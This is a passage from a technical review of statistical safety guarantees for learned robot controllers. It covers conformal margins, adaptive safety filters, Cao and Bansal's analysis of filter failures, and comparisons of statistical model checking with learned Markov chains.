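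Meeting the robot's 1% limit would take, for example, α = 0.5%, δ = 0.25% and about 535,000 starting states, all of which would have to pass. Checking more starting states takes only computation, since the model predicts the runs. The smaller α is a bigger problem, because the margins would have to cover all but the worst 0.5% of runs, and perhaps no controller would pass with margins that wide.

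The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The difference is small here, since a bound that uses only the average guarantee is still about 83% if every starting state passes. The method also assumes that the controller observes the full state and that new runs start from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

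Ma and colleagues trained controllers for seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, following a lane and flying drones past obstacles. They compared these controllers with ones from five reinforcement learning methods designed to limit safety violations. For pole balancing, their method certified safety over at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, two of the other methods had equally good guarantees, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the drones almost still.

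The researchers also measured the share of steps with a violation over runs much longer than they could certify. Their controllers had a very low share, which on every task was either far below the other methods' or close to the best of them. These longer runs provide evidence about the controllers but don't test the 83% bound, which covers only the certified steps.

### Filters that adapt during a run

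A safety filter monitors a controller and switches to a backup policy when the next action looks dangerous. The filters in two 2026 papers rely on a learned safety value, a number meant to be positive as long as the backup policy can still avoid a failure. A simple filter switches when the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. If the world model is wrong, the safety value may be wrong too, and the filter may switch too late.

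*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) proposes adapting the threshold during the run. After each step, the filter checks whether the safety value it predicted was higher than the one it computes from the new camera image. It records these overestimates and adds a high quantile of them to the threshold. If overestimates exceed this quantile too often, the filter uses a higher quantile.

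The filter guarantees that, in the long run, the controller's actions lead to a safety value below the required minimum in at most a fraction α of steps, where the user sets α. This guarantee holds for any sequence of observations, so future runs don't have to resemble past ones. But it limits violations as measured by the learned safety value, not real collisions, and the backup policy may itself be unsafe.

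The tests used two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car steered around two obstacles, sometimes with random disturbances absent from training. In the other, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives the share of steps that were unsafe according to the learned safety value.

| Task | Promised limit | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
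| Two obstacles, as in training | 20% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Two obstacles, speed and steering disturbed | 20% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Many obstacles | 10% | 28.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% |

The adaptive filter had the lowest rates in every test. On the easier task, however, the promise to stay under the 20% limit meant little, because the car was already far below it without any filter. On the harder task, the filters made the car safer but greatly reduced the number of goals it reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

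The samples are also small, with 16 runs for each result on the easier task. Even if none of those runs contains a violation, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a violation is 17%.

### Wrong predictions that look safe

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) showed how the April method can fail. In its simulation, a car entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. The April filter compares one estimate of the safety value with a later estimate from the same learned function, and in the slippery zone both were wrong in the same way. The later estimates indicated that the car was getting safer, so the filter recorded no overestimate for several steps, its threshold didn't adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

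At each step, their own filter measures the error in the world model's entire compressed internal state by comparing the predicted state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, searches within that radius for the lowest safety value, and switches to the backup policy if this value is below the threshold. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the car steered away in time.

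This is evidence against monitoring only the quantity the decision depends on when the same model provides the only check on that quantity. It isn't evidence against calibrating on violation events, because the April method never compares its predictions with real collisions. A general error signal also reacts to harmless surprises. In one of Cao and Bansal's tests, the error spiked when a tomato bounced around in a dustpan carried by a robot arm.

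That test used a physical arm, which had to throw the tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 60 recorded runs that had failed and 60 that had succeeded, each with four filters, for 480 replays in total. A third of the recordings were ordinary runs, a third included a sudden jerk, and in the remaining third the world model received camera images that were ten steps old. On ordinary runs, all the filters prevented many failures. After a jerk, the April filter and one with a fixed threshold prevented few. With old images, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

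In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, a filter called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate. But it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than the remaining two filters.

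The formal promise is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the physical arm, it says that with probability at least 75%, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most

20% + 25% + 17/T

of steps, where T is the length of the run. For a run of 150 steps, which takes ten seconds, that comes to 56%. The promise covers errors in the model's state and sets no limit on failures. Cao and Bansal write that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

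They also warn that filtering can invalidate the guarantee. The filter caps the radius because states too far from the prediction may be physically impossible. The cap comes from earlier calibration runs, so the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble them. When the filter intervenes, the backup policy may make movements that never occurred in those runs, such as pulling the arm back from the vase, and the model's errors could then exceed the cap more often than expected. Recalibrating on runs with the filter switched on could reduce this problem.

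### Learning a model or counting violations

A verifier that needs only one probability could use statistical model checking, which counts violations over many runs, instead of learning a model. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared this method with learning a Markov chain from recorded runs and computing the probability from the chain. They tested both on standard benchmark systems and random models, and gave each method the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

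Counting was significantly more accurate than using learned chains. The chains worked well for systems with few states, such as random models with 8 states, but could be far off for larger ones. Their estimates sometimes fluctuated as the amount of data grew, which makes it hard to know when to stop collecting it.

The comparison gives both methods the same amount of time, so the method that doesn't learn a chain can use the time saved for more runs. These runs were quick simulations, while a warehouse robot may need ten minutes for each. The results might therefore differ if both methods had the same limited set of runs.

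Both approaches failed on rare events. In one communication protocol, the event of interest was so unlikely that no recorded run contained it, and the learned chains gave it a probability of zero. A verifier that relied on such a chain would approve every plan. Counting also finds no events, but the number of runs gives an upper bound on the risk.

Learned models were more useful for systems that researchers can't restart thousands of times. The only data from a water treatment testbed was one long recording. The learned models predicted the next readings of three sensors with an average accuracy of at least 97%, although these readings change slowly and are easy to predict.

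One benchmark directly supports building a narrower model. To check whether a message-exchange protocol was fair, the learner had to track dozens of integer variables, and learning would have taken days. After Wang and colleagues simplified the recorded runs, learning took seconds and they could verify the fairness property. They note that finding the right level of simplification is difficult in general. An engineer who leaves out a variable that matters for safety could get a wrong answer just as quickly.

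### Comparisons with the same data

None of these studies directly tests whether calibrating on violation events gives better decisions than calibrating the whole model on the same data, but a few come close.

Ma and colleagues trained their models with extra weight on the parts of the state that the safety limits depend on. For each part, the weight is a product over all safety limits of

(effect of that part on the limited quantity / size of the limit) + 1.

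In pole balancing, the angle must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. If each side counts as a separate limit, the weight is 6 × 6 = 36 for the angle, about 2 for the position and 1 for each speed. In tests on a drone task and a driving task, this weighting led to stronger safety certificates than equal weights, and the controllers still performed well. This suggests that a model should be most accurate where the specification requires it. But both versions had conformal margins for the whole state, so the experiment compares ways of training a model, not ways of calibrating it.

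Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation*, tested the opposite approach, choosing a world model by its overall error. For each of three simulated walking or running robots, they chose whichever of two candidate models had the smaller error on held-out data, averaged over every part of the state and the reward. On one robot, the chosen model led to clearly higher reward than the rejected one. On the other two, the results were too uncertain to show which model led to higher reward. They were also too uncertain to show which led to fewer violations on any of the three robots. Choosing a model by its overall error may therefore do little for safety, but the experiment was too imprecise to show this. It also didn't test choosing a model by its error on violations.

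The tasks in all these studies are small. Most involve one vehicle or robot in a simulator, and the only physical tests of safety predictions used a small car and an arm with a dustpan. For a direct comparison, an engineer would use one set of recorded runs to recalibrate two copies of the same world model, one on the violation event and the other on its full predictions. The engineer would then run the same controller with each copy and count real violations. Because violations are rare, this would take far more runs than the 20 recordings of each kind in the dustpan test.
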